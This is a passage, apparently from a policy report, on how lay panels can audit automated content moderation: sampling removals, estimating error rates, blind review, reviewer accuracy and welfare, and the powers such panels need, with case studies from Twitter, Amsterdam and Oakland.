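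The panel should therefore appoint the technician and control the fee, even if the money comes from the platform. It should write each query in plain language, keep the technical version, and occasionally have a second technician repeat a query. It can also include questions whose answers it already knows. For example, if ten users have given the panel their removal notices, the technician's list of removals should contain all ten.

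#### What the panel may publish

Confidentiality agreements usually cover whatever remains secret after these steps, and a broad one can prevent a panel from reporting what it finds. Members might learn that 5% of removals in one language were wrong and 20% in another, but be allowed to tell only the company. Before accepting any confidential material, the panel should secure the right to publish its conclusions, the error rates behind them and the sample size.

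The panel should also publish a log of its requests, with the dates of each request and reply and the reason for any refusal. The log needn't reveal users' identities or trade secrets. The panel can state beside each refusal what it could not conclude as a result, so that nobody mistakes missing evidence for a finding of no problems.

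## Sampling decisions, reviewing them and estimating the error rate

Once a panel has a full list of decisions to draw from, how much it can find out depends on how much time its members have. Suppose 12 members meet for three hours and spend an average of 10 minutes per case. Each member can judge 18 cases, so the panel makes 216 judgements. If three members judge every case, the panel finishes 72 cases in a session.

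This panel oversees a larger platform than the hypothetical one with 10,000 posts a day, and the larger platform's software makes fewer mistakes. The panel wants to know what share of removals are wrongful.

### What 72 cases can show

The platform gives the panel a numbered list of last month's removals. The panel's statistician draws 72 numbers at random only after receiving the list, so that neither side can choose the cases. Members find that 6 of the 72 removals were wrong, which gives an estimated error rate of 8.3%.

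Another sample of 72 cases would probably have given a somewhat different figure. A 95% interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 samples. Wilson's formula, which suits small samples better than the simplest textbook formula, gives an interval of about 4% to 17% for 6 out of 72. A panel with this result could neither confirm nor contradict a figure like Meta's estimate that about 9% of its enforcement actions on Facebook are mistaken.

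A random sample of 72 removals gives almost the same precision whether the platform made 10,000 removals or a million. More sessions narrow the estimated range, but slowly. The table assumes that the panel keeps finding the same share of errors.

| Sessions | Removals reviewed | Judged wrong | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 6 | 4% to 17% |
| 4 | 288 | 24 | 6% to 12% |
| 12 | 864 | 72 | 7% to 10% |

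Comparing two groups takes many more cases. If 5% of removals are wrong in one language and 10% in another, the panel needs about 435 cases in each language to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power). That is 870 cases, or thirteen sessions. A gap between 5% and 20% needs only about 76 cases in each language, which the panel can finish in three sessions. Small differences take more cases than the panel can review. Meta claims that its newest systems cut mistakes by 13%. If that meant a fall from 10% to 8.7%, the panel would need separate samples of about 7,900 cases each for the old and new methods to confirm it.

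A small panel should therefore look for large differences and choose its comparisons before it sees any results. If it compares 20 pairs of groups that the software treats equally, it should expect about one pair to look different by chance.

The sample should also cover the whole period. Meta disclosed that a bug more than doubled its wrongful removals for a "very brief" part of the last quarter of 2025. If a bug like that lasted three days, a sample of 72 spread over the quarter would include only two or three removals from those days, and a sample from an ordinary week would include none. The panel should ask for the platform's own record of faults and, when it learns of a fault, draw a separate sample from the affected days.

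Copies of the same post can make the interval around the estimated error rate too narrow. If the software removed 5,000 copies of one harmless cartoon, several may turn up in the sample. Each belongs in the estimate because each is a wrongful removal that affected somebody. But they all come from one mistake, and the usual formula treats them as separate pieces of evidence. To correct for this, the statistician needs to know which posts are copies.

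### Posts the system left up

Missed violations are harder to measure because they are rare among the posts that stay up. If 1 in 1,000 of these posts breaks a rule, the panel would need fourteen sessions to review 1,000 of them and would find, on average, about one violation. It would have a 37% chance of finding none.

Such low rates are realistic. According to Meta's report for the first half of 2026, adult nudity and sexual activity made up 0.07% to 0.08% of views on Facebook in the second quarter, and violent and graphic content 0.20% to 0.21%. These figures count views rather than posts. Meta explains that people may see a violating post a million times or not at all, so sampling views better measures how much harm reaches users. A panel that wants to know how often the software decides wrongly should sample posts instead.

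If a random sample of *n* posts contains no violations, the true rate could still be as high as roughly 3/*n*. After 1,000 clean posts, the panel can say only that the rate is probably below 0.3%. Meta likewise publishes an upper limit instead of an estimate for its rarest violations. One example it gives is a limit of 0.04% for terrorist propaganda. To support that limit, this panel would have to review about 7,500 views without finding any violations, which would take more than 100 sessions.

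### Sampling by group and by score

The panel can get more from its time through stratified sampling, which means dividing the list into groups and drawing a random sample from each. Suppose 90% of removals are in one language and 10% in another. A simple random sample of 72 would include about seven cases in the smaller language, too few for a useful estimate of its error rate. The panel instead draws 36 cases from each language and finds two errors in the larger and six in the smaller.

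To estimate the overall error rate, the panel needs to weight each language's error rate by its share of removals, because the smaller language makes up half the sample but only a tenth of removals. The weighted rate is about 7% (0.9 × 5.6% + 0.1 × 16.7%), compared with 11% (8 errors in 72 cases) without weighting.

Sampling by score works in the same way and suits a panel that wants to advise on a threshold. On the invented platform with 10,000 posts a day and a threshold of 0.80, the software removes 258 posts. Of these, 118 score between 0.80 and 0.95 and 140 score higher. The panel draws 60 from the lower band, where raising the threshold would make a difference, and 12 from the upper. It judges 40 of the 60 and 2 of the 12 to be wrong, or 58% of the sample. Scaling these results up to the size of each band gives an estimate of about 79 wrongful removals in the lower band and 23 in the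 upper, or 40% of all removals. The true figure is 38%.

A panel can use the platform's own scores to sort posts into bands for sampling, even if it distrusts those scores. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) points out that the method stays unbiased when the classifier is inaccurate or unfair, because people make the final judgement and the sample within each band is random. With a poor classifier, the panel has to review more posts to get the same precision.

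Posts left up just below the threshold are also worth sampling. The invented platform leaves up 9,742 posts, 40 of which break a rule, so a simple random sample of 72 would usually contain no violations. But 20 of the 40 are among the 222 posts that score between 0.60 and 0.80. If the panel draws 36 posts from that band, it should find about three examples of violations that a lower threshold would catch.

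The other 20 violations are among 9,520 posts with low scores. The panel's remaining 36 cases will almost certainly include none of them, and by the 3/*n* rule, finding none would still be consistent with up to nearly 800 violations among those posts. The panel therefore learns very little from sampling near the threshold about violations that the software scores as harmless, such as insults in a language it handles badly. People who know the language may have to search for those, as digiQ did in Slovakia.

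Pinterest uses a more flexible version to measure how many views go to violating content. As Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, explain, the chance that the company samples a post rises with both its views and its risk score. A small constant in the formula means that even a post with a score near zero can enter the sample. New posts that have no score yet get a typical one, so that the system doesn't leave them out. To undo the uneven sampling, the estimate divides by each post's chance of selection:

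share of views = Σ(*v* × *y* / *p*) ÷ Σ(*v* / *p*),

where *v* is the number of views, *y* is 1 if the post breaks the rule and 0 if it doesn't, and *p* is the chance of selection. Of two posts with the same number of views, one that was ten times as likely to be drawn counts a tenth as much.

Uneven weights make the estimate of the overall rate less precise. Pinterest tracks this loss with the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted cases that would give about the same precision. It equals the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares. In the example with 60 and 12 removals, each of the 12 cases from the upper band stands for almost 12 posts, and each of the 60 from the lower band stands for about two. The 72 cases therefore estimate the overall rate only about as precisely as 36 equally weighted cases would, although the panel has learned more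 about posts near the threshold and less about the rest.

When Pinterest changes its risk model, it draws samples with both the old and the new scores and checks that the two estimates agree. A panel that samples by score can ask its platform for the same check.

### Why appeals and complaints give no error rate

Appeals cost the panel nothing to collect, and there are usually plenty of them. But people choose whether to appeal, and those with good grounds are more likely to do it. If *e* is the share of all removals that are wrong, and wrongly treated users are *k* times as likely to appeal as the others, then

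share of appealed removals that are wrong = *ek* ÷ (*ek* + 1 − *e*).

Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with platforms in 65% of the removals it reviewed under the rules on restricted goods and services. If wrongly treated users were twice as likely as others to bring a dispute, about 48% of all such removals would be wrong. If they were 19 times as likely, the figure would be about 9%. Nobody knows the actual ratio, so the 65% is compatible with either error rate. The platforms also influenced which cases the Centre could review, because they often failed to send the content.

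An overturn rate covers only disputed decisions, so it doesn't measure how much violating content a platform misses. News reports can confuse the two. MyJoyOnline's *Meta repeatedly snubs EU body over Facebook and Instagram user bans* says that on TikTok "83% of potential hate speech was not taken down". The Centre had found violations in 83% of the hate speech disputes it reviewed about TikTok, each of which began with a complaint about a post.

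The number of restored posts is a poor measure of the error rate. Meta restores content after successful appeals, after finding its own mistakes, and when circumstances change, so some restorations don't correct an error. Many errors also never lead to a restoration. User reports are a similarly poor guide to missed violations. Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the share of views that went to violating content on Pinterest and the number of confirmed user reports.

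#### What Repro Uncensored's count can show

Complaints to campaign groups have the same weakness. The monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 657 incidents from 44 countries in the first half of 2026. Infobae, which relied on another outlet's description of the group's report, attributes 514 of them to Meta's platforms, while other news reports attribute all 657 to Meta. A count of 514 in six months is about five times the 2025 rate, and 657 is more than six times. The lower figure is more plausible because it comes with a breakdown, but anyone quoting either figure should check it against the group's own report.

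Even the right count can't be turned into an error rate. The number of incidents reported to Repro Uncensored depends partly on how many people have heard of it, and news coverage of wrongful bans may bring in more reports. The group also has no total to divide by, because it can't know how many similar accounts Meta left alone or suspended for good reason.

The list includes both mistakes and decisions that Meta defends. Wells, in *Instagram suspended more than 100 LGBTQ+ and sexual health accounts in April*, reports that Meta had restored many of the accounts the group highlighted and called some of the suspensions errors. But Meta stood by its ban on Bellesa Boutique, a retailer with more than 700,000 followers, for repeated sexual solicitation. The retailer's chief executive disputes this and says Meta gave no clear examples. A panel would have to see the posts to decide who was right.

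Infobae also reports that only 98 of 296 appealed cases had a documented reply. That is a reason to investigate how Meta handles appeals, although some users may have received a reply without telling the group.

*Report accuses Meta of systematically suppressing Palestinian content* (Hamit, 2026) describes a larger collection with the same difficulty, 3,520 cases that people submitted to 7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights group, between 2021 and 2025. Only 32.5% of them involved an identifiable policy violation. People send 7amleh the cases they think are mistaken, so the other 67.5% is not Meta's error rate for all its decisions about Palestinian content. Nearly half of the 2,828 appeals that 7amleh submitted for users received no response.

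A panel can best use these collections to decide where to sample. If dozens of sexual health educators complain, the panel can ask for a list of every removal of sexual health content in the past three months and draw 72 at random. It may find that most of the removals were justified, or that the complaints covered only a small part of the problem.

### Running the session

The average of 10 minutes a case has to cover practice, a break and discussion as well as reading. If members spend seven minutes on each of their 18 cases, they need 126 minutes, which leaves 54 for the other activities.

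Panel members begin with two practice cases, which are chosen in advance and excluded from the error estimate. In each case, everyone judges the same post, and a policy adviser then explains how the rule applies. Members often discover during practice that they understand a word such as "threat" differently, and it is better to find this out before the real cases. The adviser should leave before the review starts, because members may otherwise look to her for the answer.

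#### Keeping the first verdict blind

Members then work alone. At first they see only the post, the conversation around it, the rule and any notes from a local speaker. The clerk holds back the system's decision, its score, the removal notice and the result of any appeal until members have recorded a verdict.

Hiding the system's decisions from members isn't enough if every case in the pile is a removal, because members will know what the system decided. The panel needs to mix in posts that the system left up. Posts that scored just below the removal threshold are better for this than random ones, and the panel has other reasons to review them. Most random posts will be holiday photographs and birthday wishes, so members will soon assume that anything doubtful was removed. If near-threshold posts make up half of the pile, the panel will need two sessions to review 72 removals.

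The main reason for blind review is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer without enough scrutiny. In a study by Park and colleagues, students gave high severity ratings about three times as often when they had an AI's help, and participants in the Glasgow workshops missed a manipulated ranking after they came to trust the search system. Neither study involved moderation, and the AI may have helped some students find worse failures that deserved a higher rating. But blind review adds very little work, so the panel doesn't need strong evidence to justify it.

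The panel can also measure how seeing the system's decision first affects its own members. It takes cases the system is known to have got wrong and shows the decision to a random half of the reviewers before they judge. If members spot 80% of the mistakes when they judge blind but only 60% when they see the decision first, about 82 judgements of each kind, or 14 per member, would usually be enough to detect the difference.

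Most users in a random sample never appealed, so their files contain no explanation of what they meant. Members may mistake a joke for a threat and wrongly uphold the removal. The platform could ask these users for a short explanation, without saying that a panel doubts the decision. Many won't answer, so the panel should record a verdict on every case without the explanation, then a second verdict on the cases where the user sent one. Comparing the two verdicts in those cases would show how much difference the explanations make.

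#### Discussion and the second vote

The 12 members sit in four groups of three. Each group has a different set of 18 cases, and all three members judge every case in their set. If each member is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all three will agree on about 73% of the cases. Each group then has about five cases to discuss, which allows about six minutes per case in half an hour.

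The member who disagrees with the other two should speak first and point to the words in the post and the rule that support her view. This gives someone who recognises a quotation or a dialect joke a chance to explain it. All three then vote again in private. The panel keeps both sets of votes, and decides before the audit begins which set it will use to estimate the error rate.

Discussion can also make a verdict worse. A confident member can persuade two others to abandon a correct answer, and in Hu and colleagues' online juries, discussion strengthened the leanings that members already shared. Comparing the votes before and after discussion on cases with known answers will show whether discussion corrects more mistakes than it causes. Each group should also discuss one randomly chosen case on which it agreed, because three people can be unanimous for a poor reason.

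After the second vote, the clerk reveals the rest of the file. Members can then say whether the notice was clear and whether the appeal got a proper review. If the file contains new facts about the post, such as an earlier threat to the same person, members can add a third verdict but shouldn't replace the blind one.

### Protecting the reviewers

A sample of removals is much more unpleasant than an ordinary feed, because the software flagged every post in it as breaking a rule. Știrile ProTV reports that former moderators in Kenya, who have taken legal action against Meta, described post-traumatic stress disorder and serious mental health problems. They had worked for outside firms, viewing and rating extremely graphic images for $1.50 an hour.

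These accounts come from people in a legal dispute and don't show how common such harm is or how much exposure causes it. A panel that meets for three hours a month will see far less than a full-time moderator. But some members will have joined because strangers threatened or abused them, and a similar post may affect them more than it would a professional. The panel needs these members' knowledge, so it can't deal with the risk by choosing only people who seem tough.

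Images of killings or sexual violence should go to a specialist, as suspected child abuse images do, and the panel should get a written description instead. For other disturbing posts, the clerk can put a warning on the file, show images small and in black and white, and turn off the sound. Members can enlarge an image or restore the colour if they need to. These changes may hide important details, so the panel should test them on cases with known answers before using them for the audit.

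The clerk can also scatter the worst posts through the pile so that no member has to read ten threats in a row. Members should be able to stop at any time without losing pay, and the budget should include confidential counselling that remains available for some months after a member's term ends.

Each member should also be able to skip a case without giving a reason. The clerk must then pass it to someone else. If the panel drops the posts that members find hardest to look at, the sample is no longer random, and the estimate won't apply to the most serious content. Even when skipped cases are passed on, if members from a minority group skip most of the posts that attack it, people outside the group will decide those cases. The panel should count skipped cases by type, and look for more reviewers from the group if its members often skip these posts.

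### Checking the reviewers

The estimated error rate depends on how accurately panel members judge posts. When a rule is clear, the panel can test its members by mixing in posts whose correct verdict is already known, without telling them which ones these are. Independent specialists and local speakers should agree on those verdicts beforehand. The platform shouldn't supply them, because the test would then measure whether members agree with the platform.

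If 3 of each member's 18 cases are tests, the panel reviews 60 real cases in a session instead of 72, and comparing two languages takes fifteen sessions instead of thirteen. Test cases need to be about as difficult as the real ones, because members who can recognise spam may still do badly with sarcasm.

#### What agreement can and cannot show

Agreement between reviewers is easier to calculate, but it can be high by chance when most verdicts are the same. If two members each uphold 92% of removals, they would agree about 85% of the time even if each chose verdicts at random at that rate. Actual agreement of 90% is therefore only a little better than chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, adjusts for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which here gives (0.90 − 0.853) ÷ (1 − 0.853), or about 0.32. A score of 1 means perfect agreement,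 and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Low agreement among members may mean that they understand the rule differently or that the files lack context. Members can also agree and be wrong, because they can all misunderstand the rule in the same way.

#### How much a majority vote helps

Three reviewers who are each right 75% of the time reach the right majority verdict in 84% of cases if their mistakes are independent. All three are right in 42% of cases (0.75³), and exactly two are right in another 42% (3 × 0.75² × 0.25).

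If three reviewers who are each right 75% of the time make the same mistakes on the same posts, their majority is also right 75% of the time. Real panels usually fall between this case and one where members' mistakes are independent. Suppose members are right 90% of the time on four-fifths of posts, but only 15% of the time on the rest, which use slang that none of them knows well. Their average accuracy is still 75%, and a majority of three is right 79% of the time. Adding one person who understands the slang would help more than adding ten who don't, because extra reviewers with the same background could never raise the majority's accuracy above 80%.

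Meta's *Precision* (2025), which explains how the company estimates the share of its enforcement actions that were correct, describes a way to use three reviewers that takes fewer judgements. Meta may have two people label an item and bring in a third only if they disagree. When the first two agree, the third could not have changed the majority. If each reviewer is right 90% of the time, two of them disagree in 18% of cases, so the panel would need about 2.2 judgements a case instead of three. It could finish 99 cases in a session instead of 72, with the same accuracy on the first vote. The drawback is that if the first two members both miss a joke, a third who would have recognised it never sees the post.

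(Readers who consult that page should know that its worked example contains a slip. It describes 9,800 to 9,900 of every 10,000 items as "incorrectly identified as violating", where it must mean correctly.)

#### Correcting the estimate

Even accurate reviewers can overstate a low error rate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 removals are wrong, and a panel's final verdicts are 90% accurate for both correct and wrongful removals. The panel identifies 45 of the 50 mistakes but also misjudges 95 of the 950 correct removals. It therefore reports 140 wrongful removals, more than two-thirds of which were actually correct, and an error rate of 14% when the true rate is 5%.

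The panel can correct for this with a formula that Dobi and colleagues take from Rogan and Gladen's work of 1978:

true rate = (reported rate − *f*) ÷ (*r* − *f*).

Here *r* is the share of wrongful removals that the panel recognises, and *f* is the share of correct removals that it calls wrong. In the example, (0.14 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.05, which is the true rate.

The correction greatly changes the estimate for the panel that found 6 errors in 72 cases. If *f* is 10%, its reviewers would produce about seven false alarms on average in a sample with no wrongful removals. The formula then gives a negative number, so the result is no evidence that the system made any errors. If *f* is 5% and *r* is 90%, the corrected estimate is 3.9%, with an interval from zero to about 14%.

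The panel has to estimate *f* and *r* from its test cases, which adds uncertainty. If it misjudges 5 of 100 removals known to be correct, *f* could be anywhere between about 2% and 11%. When real errors are rare, small changes in *f* affect the result much more than small changes in *r*, so most of the test cases should be correct removals. The statistician should include the uncertainty about both *f* and *r* when calculating the final interval.

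Reviewer mistakes also make groups harder to compare. If the panel's verdicts are 90% accurate, real error rates of 5% and 10% will appear as 14% and 18%. Detecting that smaller gap takes about 1,320 cases in each language instead of 435, and the panel would need 37 sessions to review them. Better training, or another local speaker, would take far less time than extra meetings. Pinterest doesn't routinely correct its main figure for reviewer mistakes, because it prefers to keep the measure simple and watch for changes in its reviewers' accuracy.

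#### Changes that come from the reviewers

Changes in how reviewers are trained or work can also shift a measured rate when the true rate hasn't changed. The share of Instagram views that Meta measured as going to adult nudity rose from 0.06%–0.07% to 0.09%–0.11% at the end of 2025. The company attributed the apparent rise to better reviewer training and changes in how reviewers worked. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave largely the same explanation for increases in several other figures a quarter earlier.

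Meta then announced that it would start using AI to help measure violations, starting with its next reports. Those reports showed that nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10%–0.11% of views to 0.07%–0.08%. Meta credited the fall to language models that caught more violations. That may be right, but if the measurement method also changed in that period, outsiders can't tell how much of the fall is real.

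A panel that replaces a third of its members every six months could easily mistake a change in its reviewers for a change in the AI's error rate. To prevent this, the clerk can have new members review a fixed set of 50 old cases. If they find more errors in these cases than their predecessors did, the panel will know that the change came from its reviewers.

#### Using a language model as a reviewer

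Pinterest now has a language model label most of its samples. According to Dobi and colleagues, this cut the cost of 1,000 labels by about 95% and made daily measurement possible. Before a model can label posts under a policy, it must meet a minimum standard on examples labelled by specialists. After that, people check a random sample of its daily labels, and the company retests it on new examples. The model's accuracy was within about 3.2% of that of Pinterest's human reviewers. Pinterest ran these tests itself and published only the relative difference, so outsiders can't tell how accurate the model or the reviewers were.

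A lay panel might use a model in the same way to label 5,000 removals, judge a random 300 of them itself, and correct the total with the Rogan and Gladen formula. If the platform's moderation system uses a similar model, both could misclassify the same posts, and the labels would make the system look more accurate than it is. Pinterest keeps its labelling model separate from the models that enforce its rules. The panel should do the same, and choose its 300 cases without regard to the model's labels.

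### When a rule has no agreed right answer

The correction formula assumes that each post has a right answer, but some rules don't provide one. For example, the people who tested IndieLabel disagreed about whether to remove every use of a slur, and it would have made no sense to call either side inaccurate.

The panel can reduce the number of such cases by asking separately whether the decision followed the rule as written and whether the rule is a good one. Members who dislike a rule can often still agree on what it says. If they can't, a second group of three should judge the post without knowing about the first group. If the two groups reach opposite verdicts, the panel classes the post separately as disputed.

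The panel should leave disputed cases out of the test set, since nobody can grade the answers, and report them separately. Suppose that out of 72 removals, members agree that 6 were wrong and 61 were right, but can't settle the other 5. The share of wrongful removals in the sample is then between 8.3% and 15.3%, depending on how one reads the rule. The panel should publish both ends of that range, each with its own sampling uncertainty. It can treat cases the same way when the platform withheld context that members needed, as long as it keeps them separate from cases where members disagreed about the rule.

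It also matters which members disagree. If older and younger members split over swearing, the platform might let each community or user choose a setting. If the only two members from a religious minority consider a post abusive and the other ten don't, a majority vote would hide the view of the people the rule is meant to protect. The panel should publish how the vote divided, with the members' reasons but not their names, and ask the platform to rewrite the rule. Until it does, the panel can't fairly count the software's decisions on those posts as mistakes, whether it removed them or left them up.

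## Powers, duties to reply and funding

The platform decides what to do with a panel's findings unless the founding agreement gives the panel some power, so even a carefully measured error rate may change nothing. The table lists six such powers, roughly from weakest to strongest, and a panel can hold several at once.

| Power | What it needs to work | What the operator is likely to object |
|---|---|---|
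| Advise | A briefing early enough to change the plan | Consultation delays launches |
| Publish | A written right to publish without approval | Findings may expose users or help people evade the filter |
| Require a reasoned reply by a deadline | A named official, a date and a definition of an adequate reply | Replies take staff time, and opponents may use them in court |
| Reverse a decision | A stored copy of the post, and staff who must carry out the ruling | Lay members may be inconsistent or restore illegal content |
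| Suspend a tool | A trigger agreed in advance, current error figures and a fallback | Harmful posts will stay up |
| Compel evidence | A law or an enforceable contract, with a penalty for refusal | Privacy, security and trade secrets |

### What each power adds

Advice places little burden on the operator and can work well when the operator's staff want to hear it. Timing matters most, because a panel that first sees a new filter a week before launch can probably improve the wording of the removal notice but not the choice of model.

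Publication lets users, journalists and regulators act on a finding that the operator would prefer to ignore. The operator can reasonably ask for two weeks to check a draft for personal data and for details that would help spammers. It shouldn't be able to edit the conclusions or delay publication beyond those two weeks.

A duty to reply forces someone at the company to make a decision and explain it. Meta has 60 days to answer the Oversight Board's recommendations. The reply to a panel should state whether the company accepts the recommendation, what it will change and by when. The agreement between them must also set out what happens if the company doesn't reply. For example, the panel could announce that the company missed the deadline and send the question to its directors.

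The power to reverse a decision helps a user directly, but only if the platform has kept the post. A lawyer can check that restoring the post would be legal without advising on whether it broke the platform's rules. The ruling should also cover identical copies, or the software may keep removing them.

The worse a tool is failing, the more good and the less harm suspending it does. On the invented platform with 10,000 posts a day and a threshold of 0.80, switching the filter off for a week would prevent 686 wrongful removals but leave up 1,120 violations that the filter would have caught. Raising the threshold to 0.95 for the same week would prevent 546 wrongful removals, about 80% as many, and leave up 280 of those violations, a quarter as many. A panel should therefore be able to order a partial suspension, such as a higher threshold, as well as a full one.

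The trigger needs to allow for chance. If the agreement lets the panel act when it is confident that more than 20% of removals are wrong, finding 18 mistakes in a random sample of 72 would not be enough, because the 95% interval runs from about 16% to 36%. If the reviewers are accurate, 24 mistakes would be enough, because the interval runs from about 24% to 45%. Wikipedia's administrators can block a faulty bot without this calculation, but the extra vandalism from losing a bot for a week does less harm than leaving threats unfiltered for that long.

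The power to compel evidence comes last because few private bodies have it, but the other powers depend on it. A panel can't know when to suspend a filter without the filter's error figures. A panel set up by contract can demand only the evidence its contract entitles it to, and may have to go to court to get it.

Civilian boards that review complaints against the police are an obvious model for moderation panels, and some in the United States can issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to produce documents or testify. A moderation panel mostly needs records that the software has already made, whereas a police board often has to reconstruct an encounter from conflicting accounts, and officers may have a right not to answer. Platforms are also harder to bind than police departments, since a city can pass an ordinance about its own police but has little power over a company based on another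 continent.

If an operator doesn't send the file for a case, a panel that can reverse decisions can rule in the user's favour, which partly substitutes for a subpoena. Appeals Centre Europe does this, but platforms can ignore its decisions, so they lose little by withholding a file. They would lose more if these default decisions were binding.

If an operator doesn't supply every file in an audit sample, the panel can publish the lowest and highest possible rates of wrongful removal. Suppose the operator supplies 60 of 72 files and the panel finds 6 wrongful removals. The rate for the full sample is between 8%, if every missing decision was right, and 25%, if every one was wrong. An operator that believes its decisions were sound has a good reason to send the other 12 files.

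### Twitter's council and advice without a duty to listen

Twitter formed its Trust and Safety Council in 2016. Around 100 organisations belonged to it when it closed, according to *Musk’s Twitter dissolves its Trust and Safety Council* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2022). The members were volunteer expert groups, not ordinary users. The council could advise on policies and products but had no say over individual posts or accounts.

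Some members of Twitter's Trust and Safety Council were already complaining in 2019, when Wired published a letter they had written to the company. Engadget's *Twitter's Trust and Safety advisors say the company isn't listening* (2019) reports that they said Twitter had sometimes gone months without answering them. They also said it gave them no warning of policy or product changes, so they could not answer journalists' questions about those changes. They asked to meet the chief executive, Jack Dorsey, to discuss the council's role.

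Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. Three members of its Trust and Safety Council resigned in protest in early December, according to Axios' *Twitter disbands Trust and Safety Council* (2022). On 12 December the company dissolved the council by email, less than an hour before a scheduled meeting. The email promised "bilateral or small group meetings" instead, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2022), a longtime council member. In CDT's *Joint Statement on the Disbanding of the Twitter Trust and Safety Council* (2022), sixteen former members said the new owners had not consulted the full council and had repeatedly postponed its meetings, although senior staff had assured members that the work would continue.

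This account comes from the members, who don't say in their statement how often Twitter had followed the council's advice in better years. But nobody disputes how easily the company ended the council. A panel's agreement can make it harder to close the panel by requiring six months' notice, published reasons and enough money for a final report.

The former members also accused Twitter's leaders of spreading false claims about the council's role, which led to "huge levels of abuse" against those who had resigned. Members had asked the company to correct the claims, but it disbanded the council instead of answering. Lay members would be more exposed than organisations with press officers and lawyers. Before a panel starts work, it should publish a plain account of what its members can and can't decide, and the operator should promise in writing to correct false statements about them.

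### Amsterdam's Participation Council and Smart Check

Amsterdam's Participation Council came much closer to a lay panel. The city's rules, the *Verordening op de Participatieraad Amsterdam* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2015), allowed up to 15 members and reserved at least a third of the seats for people who used the city's welfare and work services, sitting as individuals. The other seats were for candidates from organisations that represented such people, with no more than one seat per organisation. Members served three-year terms and could serve a second.

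The council could advise on any policy that affected these residents, whether or not the city had asked, but not on individual cases. The city's executive had to expressly consider the advice when it made a decision, but it didn't have to reply in writing or by a set deadline. The council had four weeks to answer a request for advice, with one extension of up to four weeks, and the city would disregard late answers.

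In 2021 the city showed the council its plans for Smart Check, a model that would pick out welfare applications for investigation. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by three news organisations, reports that the members remained sceptical after two more meetings and advised the city in March 2022 to stop. They argued that the model threatened citizens' rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

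The city followed part of this advice. It cut the number of variables and removed those that could introduce bias, including age. The version it tested used 15 pieces of information about each applicant, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register. But the city continued the project, which its data protection officer, a commission on personal data and the consultancy Deloitte had all approved. Only one body objected, and it was the only one with welfare recipients among its members.

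The first tests, in May 2022, showed that the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The team reweighted the training data, and the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants disappeared. In spring 2023 the city began a pilot on almost 1,600 real applications. This time the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women.

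Accounts of the pilot conflict. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, although the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists, who obtained the model and its results through a public records request, found that it flagged more applicants than intended and was no better than caseworkers at choosing which ones to investigate. According to both accounts, the city could not rule out discrimination. The alderman responsible ended the project for that reason in November 2023, 20 months after the council had advised doing so, and the elected city council later backed him.

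The city had spent roughly €500,000 by its own estimate, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, some of it before the council gave its advice. The members identified the risk that ended the project, but they didn't predict which groups the model would treat unfairly, and nobody could have known that without a test. Shortly before the alderman's decision, an outside adviser, Hans de Zwart, had also urged the city to stop. The members' clearest effect was on the variables. The pilot's results probably mattered more to the decision to stop than a letter from the previous year.

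Stopping Smart Check didn't give applicants a fair system either, because the city went back to using caseworkers, who it had found were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. A panel with the power to suspend a moderation tool should ask for error figures on whatever will replace it, even if the replacement is human reviewers.

#### How the city replaced its critics

The city abolished the Participation Council in January 2024, two months after the alderman stopped Smart Check. The official reason, given in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024), was that an evaluation had found the arrangement was not working properly. The decision doesn't mention Smart Check, and the timing alone isn't evidence of retaliation. For about a year afterwards, the city consulted welfare organisations but had no standing council.

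Dutch law requires cities to give welfare recipients a voice, so Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) set up a new council of six to twelve members, with six weeks to give advice. City staff must explain policy questions to the members, keep the minutes and write up the members' advice as they wish. This will help people who have never drafted a formal opinion, but it puts employees of the organisation under review in charge of the text.

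The executive chose all the first members and can dismiss a member for poor performance or other serious reasons. It still has no duty to answer advice in writing. Nobody who sat on the old council may join the new one. The city says new people should get a turn, but the rule also excludes everyone who gained experience by reviewing Smart Check. An amendment in October 2025, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijziging van de Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), opened membership to experts and others whom the executive considers suitable. The aim is now for at least six members to be welfare recipients or representatives of their organisations, so a full council could have no recipients.

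A moderation panel can avoid much of this if the operator cannot change its founding rules alone. For example, changes to the panel's membership or powers could require the consent of two-thirds of its members or of an outside trustee.

### Oakland's commission and a public defeat

Oakland, California, has a Privacy Advisory Commission that reviews surveillance technology under a city ordinance. It has nine seats: one for each of the seven council districts, one at-large and one for the mayor's representative. The commission advises the elected city council, which makes the decisions.

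In October 2025 the commission voted 4–2 against a proposal for licence-plate cameras from Flock Safety, a surveillance company. Members were concerned about the company and about who might obtain the data, according to Davis Vanguard's *Oakland Committee Rejects $2.25M Surveillance Contract with Flock Safety* (2025). The proposal then went to a committee of four council members. More than 100 people signed up to speak, most against the contract, and the committee split 2–2, as Oakland North's *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate-reader contract* (2025) reports. The tie seemed to have blocked the proposal.

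A month later the full council decided against the commission on the most important question. It approved a two-year contract worth $2 million by 7 votes to 1, according to Hoodline's *Oakland City Council Approves $2M Contract with Flock Safety Amid Privacy Concerns* (2025). The contract also allowed privately owned cameras to join the network.

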